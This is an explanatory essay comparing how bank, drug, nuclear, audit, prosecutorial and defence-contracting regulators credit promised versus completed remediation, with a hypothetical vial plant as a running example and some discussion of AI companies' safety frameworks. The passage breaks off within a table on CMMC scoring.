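# Promised fixes and finished fixes: how regulators weigh remediation plans, and how AI safety frameworks could

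## Plans to fix, finished fixes and the evaluation date

A remediation plan is a firm's written statement of how and by when it will correct a fault that a regulator has recorded. Bank examiners, drug inspectors and nuclear regulators routinely receive such plans and have to decide how much weight to give them before they are carried out. AI companies now publish similar plans, describing safeguards they intend to build for models they may already be running.

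A hypothetical example will define the terms. A company fills 200,000 glass vials a month with an injectable drug. On 1 March, an inspector finds that the ventilation in the filling room has worn out and that particles get into about 10 in every 10,000 vials. The company does not dispute the finding. Its managers give the inspector a plan to replace the ventilation by 30 September, with a contractor's quotation attached. They expect the replacement to reduce contamination to 1 vial in 10,000. The inspector has to decide that day what to do about the plant.

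The inspector's formal record of the ventilation fault is a *finding*. The inspector judges the plant as it stands on the *evaluation date*, which is 1 March. The term is useful because the inspector would judge the same plant differently on 1 October, and anyone who reads a good plan in March can easily judge the plant as it is expected to be in October.

The plan promises to cut the rate by 9 in 10,000. Suppose the inspector thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the company finishes on time with ventilation that performs as described, and so counts only 3 of those 9. The plan's *credit*, the share of the promised risk reduction that a reviewer counts in the firm's favour, is then one third. The *discount* is the part the reviewer doesn't count, here the other 6. Examiners in the regimes below use lists of factors and their own judgment rather than sums like this one, but a decision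 to wait for a firm implies some such number.

Suppose the managers also put extra staff on the line that same morning to hold every vial up to a lamp, which cuts the rate of bad vials leaving the plant to 4 in 10,000. This is an *interim measure*, a temporary protection that operates until the permanent fix, here the new ventilation, is ready. Only the interim measure is operating on the evaluation date.

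Someone has to inspect the work in October. *Verification* is a check that the company made the promised fix, in this case that the ducts are installed and the filters match the plan. *Validation* is a check that the fix works and keeps working, which takes air samples and counts of rejected vials over some months. *Closure* is the regulator's formal decision that the company has corrected the finding.

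### Who judges, and with what powers

In the United States, bank examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, normally issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) when they find a serious weakness. An MRA is a demand that the bank correct the weakness. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains that examiners communicate it confidentially to the bank's management and board, and that supervisors can go further by lowering the bank's supervisory rating, which is also confidential, or starting an enforcement action. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 1,007 such demands open at community banks alone, including those of a more urgent type. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) also requires examiners to write into each MRA what management has committed to do, by when, and who is responsible,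 so the bank's promise is part of the finding from the start. Both agencies rewrote their instructions to examiners in 2026 to concentrate on faults that threaten a bank's finances, and the Federal Reserve reviewed its open safety-and-soundness findings to close or downgrade those that no longer fitted.

After inspecting a drug factory, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to send a warning letter, a public notice that the firm has significantly violated the law and must correct the violation. Stronger measures include recalls, seizure of goods, injunctions, civil penalties and prosecution, and under its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) the FDA can take these without first sending a letter. The agency posts warning letters on its website and leaves them there after the firm has fixed the problems, adding a notice of closure. Hospital buyers can therefore read more about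 a drug plant's faults than depositors can about a bank's.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the operator has the burden of making it. In British nuclear power, the operator writes and owns the safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it. A site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, so a weak one can delay a project or lead to formal action. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, also requires the operator to make clear how it is dealing, or will deal, with any outstanding safety issue, so the argument has to cover unfinished work. ONR publishes reports on many of its decisions, but the full safety case usually stays with the operator. Aviation also uses safety cases, with a mixed record. The ONR guide has an appendix on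 the failings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006.

These agencies define their terms for checking a fix differently. The FDA uses "verification" to cover both whether a fix is complete and whether it is effective. The OCC uses "validation" to cover both, but it forbids examiners to keep a finding open just to see whether the correction lasts. "Validated" in a bank's file therefore does not necessarily mean that the fix keeps working, as the definition above requires.

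### Why regulators accept plans

Large faults take time to correct. The vial company's contractor has to build and install the equipment, and a rushed job could leave the filling room with new faults. The OCC asks examiners to weigh the urgency of a finding against "the benefits of a carefully planned and implemented solution". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, guidance from 2013 that the agency has said it will amend, allows repairs to last longer than a full examination cycle if the plan includes interim progress targets. Under this guidance, the first date for an MRA may also be only an estimate, since the bank may need to plan before it knows how long the work will take.

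A regulator that doesn't wait for a firm to finish its fixes often has to go to court, which is slow. The FDA must do so for a seizure or an injunction, and a contested case over the vial plant could well last longer than the seven months in the plan. It might also leave hospitals without the drug. The threat of enforcement is sometimes weaker than it looks. The FDA gives the example of a violation serious enough for seizure, where it may decide not to seize the goods on hand because they are worth too little to meet its own threshold. Where public protection allows, the agency normally gives a firm the chance to correct a fault voluntarily before it turns to enforcement.

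Firms also know their own systems better than an outside inspector does. An OCC examiner must state what a bank has to fix but must not prescribe in detail how, and if the cause of a fault is unclear, the examiner directs management to find it. ONR wants the people who will use a safety case to help write it, so that it matches how the plant really runs. Responsibility matters too, because an inspector who designed the new ventilation would be poorly placed to criticise it in October.

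Regulators also want to hear about faults they have not found. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, their April memo to Federal Reserve supervision staff, Guynn and Williams (2026) set a presumption that staff will issue a non-binding observation instead of an MRA when a bank identifies its own deficiency and promptly starts to correct it in a way that they judge reasonable. A plan to start the work does not meet this condition. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), dated 24 September, has since added guidance on further issues.

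### Why they discount them

The vial company's managers needed only a few days and a contractor's quotation to produce their plan, while the ventilation itself may cost millions. They could have submitted the same plan whether or not they intended to do the work, so the inspector can learn little about their intentions from the text alone. A signed order with a deposit paid is stronger evidence, because a firm that intended to do nothing would be unlikely to spend the money. The FDA will not close a case based on a firm's statement that it has acted or will act.

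A firm also has less incentive to keep its promise once the threat passes. The managers wrote their plan in March, while an inspector was in the building. By June the inspector has gone, and the money needed for the ventilation could buy a second filling line instead. The work can slip even if nobody lied in March. Regulators therefore try to keep some of the threat in place. When the FDA decides to rely on a promised correction, it recommends that staff send the firm a letter saying so. The letter may add that the agency can act without further notice if the violation persists. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a finding typically stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has corrected it.

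Harm can also occur before the due date, however honest the firm is. At 10 bad vials in 10,000, the plant produces 200 bad vials a month, so it will produce 1,400 between 1 March and 30 September even if the company finishes the fix on time. The lamp inspection reduces that total to 560. Only a better interim measure, an earlier date or a smaller output can reduce these numbers further. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve guidance, the time allowed to a bank whose survival is in doubt should reflect the possibility that delay will increase losses to the deposit insurance fund.

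A finished fix may also fail, for instance if the particles come from the stoppers and the ventilation was never the main cause. The OCC labels a finding "past due" if the bank misses its date or if it meets the date with a correction that proves ineffective. That seems right, because repairing the wrong part on time doesn't help the people who receive the vials.

### "Is it safe now?" and "is this firm likely to become safe?"

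Most of the confusion about remediation plans comes from treating these two questions as one. On 1 March, the answer to "is it safe now?" depends on the rate of bad vials leaving the plant, which is 10 in 10,000, or 4 in 10,000 with the lamp inspection. The ventilation plan gets no credit on this question, even if the company has never missed a deadline. The answer to "is this firm likely to become safe?" depends on the company's record, whether it has set the money aside, and whether it has met its dates so far.

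Whether the plant may keep shipping vials this month depends on its present condition, but the choice between going to court and giving the managers until September depends largely on how likely they are to fix the problems. An inspector who confuses these two questions might let a persuasive plan excuse a dangerous production line, or treat a bad ventilation system as proof that the managers will never fix it.

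The separation gets harder when a regulator judges a period rather than a single day. Over the twelve months from 1 March, without the lamp inspection, the plant would produce 2,400 bad vials if nobody fixed the ventilation and 1,500 if the company fixed it on time. A reviewer who has to estimate harm over the year is right to give the plan some weight. Bank examiners are often in this position, since the OCC standard for an MRA is whether a practice, if continued, could reasonably be expected to cause material harm. They also consider how the bank's "remediation efforts" reduce the likelihood of that harm. The phrase plainly covers a control that already limits losses, but it is less clear whether it covers one that exists only on paper.

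ONR keeps the two questions further apart. A safety case for an early design can be largely a statement of future intent, because no plant exists yet that could cause harm. For an operating plant, the arguments and evidence have to be fully developed, and the operator should show how it will control a hazard before the risk materially exists. When a periodic review finds a shortfall, ONR expects the operator to identify any temporary measures needed for continued operation, if continued operation can be justified at all. ONR also expects the operator to set out permanent improvements, but good plans for these do not make up for missing temporary measures.

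AI safety frameworks raise the same problem, but the practice around them is less settled. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is voluntary. The company's chief executive and a designated officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate, with board approval in some cases, so the company acts as both manager and, to a large extent, inspector. The policy provides for regular risk reports, each with a "coverage date", which is equivalent to an evaluation date. A report has to list the safeguards in place on that date, and plans go under a separate heading. Anthropic also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and acknowledges that work on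 them can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

Earlier practice was looser. In an October 2024 entry on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic listed security controls that it planned to implement and said that many were already in place, but did not specify which. Readers could not tell from the list how secure the models were at the time.

If a company has promised a safeguard but does not yet have it when someone assesses the model, the safeguard should count for nothing as protection on that day. If a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) in March, security that arrives in September will not get them back. The promise may still count as evidence about the company's prospects, and how much depends on the reasons for discount given above.

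## What a firm gains by filing a plan

The vial company's managers submitted their ventilation plan because they hoped it would change what the inspector did next. The protection a plan gives the firm is its *regulatory shield*, which the inspector can work out by comparing what will happen now with what would have happened without the plan. If the inspector would have let the plant run until September anyway, the plan gives the firm no protection, and the inspector can read it simply for information. If the inspector would otherwise have asked a court to stop production, the plan has given the company seven months of sales.

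Most plans give the firm more time. A drug maker that delays ventilation work keeps its money for a few more months, while the people who receive its vials bear the risk. Some plans also keep the firm's faults secret, which mostly harms customers, since a hospital can't avoid a supplier because of faults it doesn't know about. A plan can earn a lighter penalty, which weakens the warning to other drug makers. It can also help a firm avoid a formal order, which is valuable because breaking an order brings further penalties, while breaking a voluntary promise may lead only to another meeting. Drug companies, for instance, try to answer an inspector's observations within 15 working days in the hope of avoiding a warning letter. The largest gain is usually permission to continue, whether that means shipping vials next week or winning approval for a product while some work is unfinished.

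The timing of the benefit also matters. The vial company gets its extra months as they pass, and no later decision can take them back. If a reduced fine depends on finished work, the firm has to finish the work before it gets the reduction. A reviewer should be most careful with a plan that gives the firm the whole benefit on the day it files.

### Twelve months of secrecy for auditors

The clearest protection in US law for firms that fix their problems is section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 statute that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit public companies. The Board's inspectors examine a sample of a firm's audits, along with its quality controls, which include how it trains, supervises and checks its own auditors. Criticisms of those controls go into Part II of the inspection report, which the Board must at first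 keep secret. If the firm addresses a criticism to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date, that criticism stays secret permanently. Congress intended this as an incentive. In PCAOB's 2006 *Board Issues Releases on Process for Firms to Address Quality Control Criticisms*, acting chairman Bill Gradison said that early experience with the large firms generally supported the idea.

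PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes the procedure. The 12 months start when the Board issues its final report, although the firm sees a draft some weeks earlier. Inspection staff expect firms they inspect every year to send a preliminary plan within 60 days, and the staff comment on drafts. The firm must submit its evidence by the last day of the 12 months. If it submits nothing, the Board publishes the criticisms. Otherwise the staff assess the firm's work on each criticism and make a recommendation, and the Board decides. A firm that loses has 30 days to request a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That review is also secret, according to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*. The Board publishes the criticism unless the SEC overturns its decision.

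A firm does not have to cure the fault to keep its secrecy. It has to show "substantial, good faith progress" towards the relevant objective. In PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process* (2013), the staff list five criteria:

- whether the firm changed anything;
- whether the change addresses the criticism;
- whether its design suits the problem;
- how far the firm had put it into operation by the deadline;
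- whether it works, or can be expected to.

Under a supplement from October 2024, staff ignore anything a firm does after the 12-month deadline, but they may accept later evidence about something it did before. Suppose a firm introduces a compulsory checklist in month 10 and finds in month 14 that its auditors are using it properly. The staff can consider that result, but they would ignore a checklist introduced in month 13.

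To earn some credit for unfinished work, a firm has to show that the work, by its nature, could not have been completed in 12 months. It also has to produce a project plan and evidence of steps already taken, such as approval by its leaders or a commitment of staff and money. Without a convincing reason for the delay, the regulator's staff treat the action as late. This seems a sensible way to credit a promise, because the firm has to give something up before the deadline to get the credit.

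### How often firms fail, and how late the public hears

Many firms do not meet even this standard. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) reports that the Board ruled on 92 inspection reports in 2023 and was satisfied on every criticism in about 60% of them. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) puts the figure for 2024 at about 66% of 101 reports. Over the two years, firms failed on at least one criticism in more than a third of cases, although they had sent the staff at least two drafts on average and received comments on them. Some of these firms may have fixed most of their faults, since a report counts as failing if the Board is dissatisfied with the fix for a single criticism.

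Firms that fail to satisfy the Board also keep their criticisms secret for much longer than 12 months. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* lists the criticisms that the Board released in February 2025, including some from a report on Turner, Stone & Company dated 28 February 2022. Those criticisms stayed secret for almost three years, nearly two of them after the deadline. Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* reports that criticisms of Ernst & Young from the 2020 inspection cycle came out only in March 2025. Investors who read such reports learn what the firm was like several years ago.

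Deloitte's case was the fourth in a row about its staff failing to report their financial holdings as the firm's independence policies required. In its internal checks, 26% of sampled partners and principals had left something out, then 34%, 25% and 20%. Deloitte told Thomson Reuters that it had begun a multi-year effort, including technology to spot conflicts as they arise. That may well be the right repair, but a 12-month test is poorly suited to repairs of this kind, because the firm can make real progress every year and still fail the test.

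The opposite error is also possible. *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper the PCAOB posted for discussion in 2026, covers 34 firms. The staff found that strong, well-documented action could earn a favourable decision even when later inspections found the same fault, and that badly designed action could not earn one even when later results were good. One argument for this approach is that inspectors see only part of a firm's work, so one year's results can mislead. But it also makes the Board's satisfaction better evidence of effort than of safety, and a firm can keep a criticism secret while the fault continues.

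The rule remains in force, and the PCAOB expanded two more inspection reports under it on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026). But remediation is among the subjects it put to an outside advisory group last summer as part of an overhaul of inspections.

### Did the audits improve?

The fixes do seem to affect audit quality. Aobdia (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies*, found that firms in which PCAOB inspectors had identified more firm-wide faults tended to do worse audits. Further evidence suggested that leaving the faults uncorrected lowered audit quality. The size of that effect is hard to estimate because firms that leave faults uncorrected may also be worse in other ways.

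Audit firms have reasons to resist remediation. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, point out that it is likely to raise fees and lead auditors to issue more adverse opinions on their clients' internal controls, and an auditor can lose the client over either. They nevertheless found that auditors issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts did contain misstatements, after inspectors reported more deficiencies in internal control audits. Fees also rose, which suggests that the firms were doing extra work. However, these deficiencies were in the published part of the inspection reports, so the study supports inspection in general but provides little evidence on whether the promise of secrecy helps.

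Publication can matter a good deal to small firms. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 reports whose secret portions the Board had released between 2004 and 2012. Among US firms that the Board inspects every three years, the number of published faults affected their decisions to deregister, which means giving up public company audits. The threat of publication presumably gives these firms a strong reason to fix their faults, but the largest firms have failed remediation repeatedly and continued to audit public companies.

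Recent inspection results look much better. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that chance explains the four largest firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. Anyone who uses later inspections to confirm that a fix worked needs to know whether the improvement came from better auditing or from a change in how inspectors work or how strict they are, since either could explain it.

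### Credit from prosecutors

Remediation can help a company under criminal investigation avoid charges, a far greater gain than secrecy. On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers all corporate crime except antitrust. If a company voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates, and remediates in a "timely and appropriate" way, prosecutors will decline to charge it unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. The company also pays no penalty and has no monitor, according to *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. A monitor is an outsider whom the company pays to check its reforms for a period and report to the prosecutors.

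A company that narrowly fails to qualify for these terms still benefits, for example if it cooperated and remediated but reported too late for its disclosure to count as voluntary. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, it can normally expect an agreement not to prosecute that lasts less than three years, again with no monitor, and a penalty reduced by 50% to 75%. The Criminal Division's May 2025 version had fixed the reduction at 75%. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement* describes the conditions as demanding. Companies must analyse the root cause, discipline those responsible and control the use of personal and disappearing messages for business.

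Prosecutors also distinguish between controls that a company has designed and controls that it has implemented and tested. The department's Justice Manual, its standing instructions to prosecutors, has them assess a compliance programme both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges. A company whose controls were useless at the time of the offence can therefore still earn credit for what it has built since. The manual also warns prosecutors against a "paper program". The September 2024 revision of the Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* has them ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice.

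A company that paid bribes through foreign agents might now want two managers to approve every payment to an agent. The control is designed once the lawyers have written the rule, and implemented once the payment system rejects any such transfer with only one approval. To test it, auditors could try to make a payment with one approval, or search last quarter's transfers for exceptions. In the terms used earlier, checking that the payment system is set up this way is verification, and the auditors' testing is validation.

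The distinction matters more now that monitors are rarer. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says the new policy continues the department's move away from monitors. A monitor could find out two years after a settlement that nobody was following the two-approval rule. Without one, prosecutors mostly rely on what the company can prove when the case settles, so they should give little credit for a control that has been designed but not put into use.

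### Does credit produce real fixes?

In the 2003 article *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that credit of this kind often rewards appearances. Krawiec noted that many branches of US law reduce a company's liability if it can show an effective internal compliance system. A court can easily see a code of conduct, a hotline and a training log, but it can't easily tell whether employees behave any differently. A company can therefore get most of the legal benefit by copying the visible parts, and Krawiec found little evidence that such systems reduced misconduct. If Krawiec is right, the public loses because the law deters less than it should and companies spend heavily on systems that do little.

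Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the case for cooperation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion and move up to warnings, civil penalties, prosecution and finally loss of the licence only as far as the firm's behaviour requires, and should come back down if the firm starts to cooperate. Persuasion costs little, which leaves more money to pursue firms that refuse. Starting with punishment tends to make managers defensive, so they hide faults and contest every point. An inspector who opens with a lawsuit against the vial company will probably end up talking to its lawyers, when a conversation with its managers might have put extra staff on checking vials by the afternoon.

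These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach depends on a regulator who notices when a firm breaks its word and is prepared to escalate. Krawiec doubted that anyone could notice reliably. If a firm can easily imitate cooperation, a responsive regulator will stay at the persuasion stage indefinitely. The PCAOB's secrecy rule also provides only one penalty, publication, which was the same for Deloitte's fourth failure as for its first.

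Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether companies keep such promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a 2010 study of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. These findings give reason to doubt the usual remediation plan, which comes from a firm that inspectors have just found at fault and that is trying to avoid a sanction.

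*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found better results among facilities that had reported their own violations to the environmental regulator and committed to self-policing. Regulators then inspected these facilities less, but the facilities' compliance and environmental performance still improved. Companies that report themselves unprompted are probably already better run, so this supports leniency for self-reporting, as in the Justice Department's policy, more than leniency for firms that inspectors have caught. The two studies suggest that cooperation works when a regulator keeps watching, and that a firm's record is a better guide to its future conduct than its plan is.

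### Signs that a plan is mainly protection

Four features suggest that a firm wrote its plan mainly for protection, although an honest plan can have any of them.

**The plan arrives just before a decision.** Timing alone proves little, because honest firms also file close to regulators' deadlines. The reviewer should find out when the firm first knew about the problem. An audit firm often hears of a likely criticism during the inspectors' fieldwork, well before the final report starts the 12-month remediation period. If its first serious plan appears in month 11, the firm should have to explain the delay. PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, which the Board has not adopted, counts an early start in a firm's favour and a delayed, reactive one against it.

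**A plan can fail because it promises documents rather than changes.** The PCAOB analysis of 34 firms gives several examples. One firm claimed that all its staff exercised due professional care but supplied no records to support this. Another revised its audit programme but ended up with procedures much like the old ones. At a third, only two of the seven partners who review other partners' audits attended the training meant to improve those reviews. Documents can be real fixes, and PCAOB staff looked favourably on new templates and checklists when firms made them compulsory. A reviewer can ask who will have to work differently under the plan, and what will happen if they don't.

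If a plan's first milestone comes two months after the regulator's decision, nobody can check whether the firm is following the plan before the firm has got what it wanted. Some repairs take years, but even those have early stages that can be checked, such as a signed contract or the first of several production lines. The PCAOB draft treats monitoring that a firm has planned but not carried out as a negative sign.

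**No one loses anything if the plan fails.** A firm has something to lose if it has already spent money on the plan, and so does a manager whose bonus depends on the result. The measures that helped firms in the staff analysis included financial penalties and consequences for promotion. Regulators can also impose penalties. The PCAOB guidance warns that a firm which submits only its favourable monitoring results may face an enforcement referral, and it cites a 2009 case in which the Board revoked the registration of Drakeford & Drakeford, partly for a misleading statement about its evidence of improvement. Such penalties make lying riskier, but they don't punish a firm that promises sincerely and then loses interest.

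The ventilation plan does rather badly on these tests. The managers produced it on the day of the decision, although they must have known earlier that the ventilation was wearing out. Its only date is seven months away, and they have spent no money on it and done no work beyond getting a quotation. In its favour, it promises a physical change to the plant. The managers could strengthen it within a week or two by agreeing to cut output if the contractor misses an early date.

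## Sorting measures by what exists on the evaluation date

The vial company promised a single repair, but many plans list dozens of measures, some already running and others barely started. A reviewer has to find out how far along each one was on the evaluation date. Seven statuses are enough to describe their progress for most purposes.

| Status | What exists | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
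| Goal | An intention | The firm's own statement |
| Funded plan | Money, dates and a person responsible | An approved budget or a signed order |
| Finished design | A specification that someone could build from | Final, approved drawings or rules |
| Partly deployed | A measure that runs in some of the places that need it | A list of where it runs and where it doesn't |
| Fully deployed | A measure that runs everywhere it should | An inspection of the sites, settings or logs |
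| Tested | A result showing that the measure does its job | The test method, the results and the tester's name |
| Working over time | A measure that has kept working in ordinary use | Several months of records, including failures |

On 1 March the new ventilation is only a goal, because the managers have nothing more than a quotation for it. The lamp inspection counts as fully deployed once staff are checking every vial, even if nobody has yet tested whether it cuts the rate from 10 bad vials in 10,000 to 4. The inspector could test this that afternoon by adding 50 bad vials to the line. If the managers are right, the staff should catch about 30.

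A goal, a funded plan and a finished design don't protect anyone yet. Firms don't always reach these stages in that order, so if a company has finished a design but has no money to build it, the reviewer should record both facts. Partial deployment is harder to judge. New ventilation on one of two filling lines protects the people who receive that line's vials, but a lock on one of two doors may do very little, since a thief can use the other.

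### Assigning a status

A reviewer can work through a plan as follows:

1. Split it into measures that are each either present or absent. Nobody can check "better security", but anyone with access can check whether every staff account needs a second login step.
2. Write down what each measure has to cover, such as two filling lines or 400 accounts. Without this, "fully deployed" has no clear meaning.
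3. Start from the status the firm claims and ask for the evidence in the table. If the firm can't produce it, move down until the evidence fits.
4. Ignore work done after the evaluation date, but accept later evidence about earlier work, as PCAOB staff do when they judge an audit firm's fixes.
5. If a measure needs several parts to work, give it the status of the least advanced part. An alarm that nobody answers at night is only partly deployed.

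PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's financial controls, ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. Under the standard, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working, which supports moving a measure down when the evidence is thin.

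The wording of a plan can make its measures hard to sort. "We are implementing" can describe anything from a signed order to a system that lacks only its last component, so the reviewer should ask where the measure is running today. "We have processes to" is worse, because it sounds like a description of current practice but may refer to a document nobody has opened. An AI company that "has processes to" detect misuse should be able to produce the last few cases its staff caught, with dates. "Designed to" gives only a measure's purpose, so a firm can truthfully use it for a measure that has never worked.

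Writers may use these phrases honestly, because they are summarising forty measures in a sentence or do not know the exact state of the work. A fixed date, such as the coverage date in Anthropic's risk reports, helps because "we have" then refers to a particular day.

### The year-end rule in financial reporting

Auditors of many US public companies apply a strict version of this test every year. *AS 2201* requires the auditor to give an opinion on whether the company's internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, was effective on a specified date, normally the last day of the financial year. A material weakness is a fault in those checks that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting through. If even one exists on that date, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion stating that internal control was not effective.

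The standard has no exception for a company with a good remediation plan. Having correct accounts doesn't help the company either, because the severity of a weakness depends on the errors it could let through. Management may describe its fixes in the annual report, but the auditor should decline to give an opinion on any made after year end.

A different control can spare the company a finding of material weakness if it is already operating. Suppose nobody checks the invoices that a warehouse enters, but the finance director compares the totals with bank records every month, closely enough to catch any material error. The auditor must consider this comparison when deciding whether the missing invoice check is a material weakness. The finance director's comparison serves the same purpose as the lamp inspection at the vial plant.

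A company that discovers a weakness in the autumn can still fix it by year end, but it has to leave time for testing. The auditor tests the new control's design (whether it would catch errors if competent people followed it) and then its operation (whether competent people do follow it). The control must have been in effect for "a sufficient period" to allow both tests, though the standard sets no minimum number of days. If the company starts a daily bank reconciliation on 1 November, the auditor will have about forty to examine by 31 December. If it starts on 28 December, there will be only a handful, and the auditor will probably conclude that the weakness still existed at year end.

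The company doesn't have to wait a full year after that opinion to have its fix checked. Under PCAOB's *AS 6115*, it can choose a later date and engage its auditor to report on whether that weakness still exists. The procedure is voluntary, and management must first gather its own evidence that the new control is both well designed and working in practice. The date also has to suit the control. Almost any date will do for a daily check, but an auditor can typically test a check on the quarterly accounts only when a quarter ends. A control that affects the whole company takes longer to prove than a daily reconciliation. Bank supervisors also have to decide how long to watch a fix.

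The year-end rule is harsh for the company that finished its repair on 28 December, because it gets the same adverse opinion as a company that did nothing. But a few days of records can't show whether staff will still be doing the reconciliation in February. The auditor's opinion would also be less useful to investors if it grouped controls that work with controls that only look promising.

### How US defence contractors earn their score

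The US Department of War, also known as the Department of Defense, scores its contractors' cybersecurity. Many contractors hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. They must protect it by meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessments of contractors under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme let the department "verify the implementation" of its security standards, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

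The programme has three levels, and Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. An assessor starts at 110 points and subtracts for each requirement that the contractor has not met. The text of the rule, in the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, sets the deductions:

- 5 points for each of 42 requirements whose absence could let an attacker significantly exploit the network or take restricted information;
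- 3 points for each of 14 requirements whose absence has a specific and confined effect;
- 1 point for each of 51 requirements whose absence has a limited or indirect effect.

The deduction for two other requirements varies. A contractor loses 5 points if no one uses multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, and 3 if only remote users and administrators use it. It loses 5 points if it has no encryption and 3 if its encryption lacks federal validation. The remaining requirement is an up-to-date system security plan, which describes the contractor's systems. The assessor cannot complete the assessment without it. A contractor with that plan and nothing else would score −203.

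The contractor must also have a plan of action and milestones (POA&M) for every unmet requirement, listing the tasks, resources and dates for meeting it. These plans earn no points because the score measures implementation. Under the rule, a plan "is not a substitute for a completed requirement", and an assessor marks a missing control as not met even if the contractor has a plan for it. Drafts and unapproved policies don't count as evidence either.

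The contractor earns partial credit for multi-factor authentication because of the protection that already exists, not for making progress. Contractors usually start with remote users and administrators, who are few and more critical, so a half-finished rollout already covers their accounts.

As an exception, an assessor counts a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" if the contractor is dealing with the fault in an operational plan of action and can show progress. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) points out that this plan, unlike a POA&M, has no timeline. The exception makes sense when a control the contractor already runs develops a fault, such as a security update failing on a few laptops. If an assessor applied it to a control the contractor had never installed, the contractor would get full points for promising to install it.

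### Conditional status

The 110-point scale is older than the CMMC programme. McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's guide, lists what the programme added, including a minimum score, a set of requirements that contractors must meet whatever their score, and a deadline for finishing the rest. A contractor that falls short of 110 can obtain a conditional status if it satisfies three conditions, which appear in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the regulation:

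- Its score is at least 80% of the maximum, which means 88 out of 110.
- Each unmet requirement is worth only 1 point. The sole exception is encryption that the contractor uses but that lacks federal validation, which costs 3.
- The unmet requirements do not include any of six that the regulation names: control of external connections, control of publicly posted information, the system security plan, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of physical access.

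Conditional status lasts at most 180 days, a limit that the department's acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025) repeats. Within that time, a further assessment of only the unmet requirements must confirm that the contractor has met them all, or the status expires. A contractor that assessed itself the first time also does this assessment itself, but if an accredited outside firm did the first one, an accredited firm must do this one too.

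Level 1, for less sensitive information, allows no deferrals. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive work. It also sets an 80% minimum and a 180-day limit, but a contractor can't begin a Level 3 assessment until it has a perfect score at Level 2.

Contractors with conditional status remain eligible for contracts while they finish the work, according to Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy that prepares contractors for assessment. The department is therefore relying on a promise for up to six months. It limits the risk with two safeguards that the vial company's plan lacked: it accepts promises only for minor items, and a contractor automatically loses its status if it doesn't finish the work in time.

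### A contractor with 95 requirements met

If a contractor has met 95 of the 110 requirements and has written a good plan for each of the other 15, its result depends on which 15 are unmet. In the table, "minor" means a 1-point requirement that the regulation allows contractors to defer.

| Missing requirements | Points lost | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minor ones | 15 | 95 | Yes |
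| 14 minor ones, and encryption lacks federal validation | 17 | 93 | Yes |
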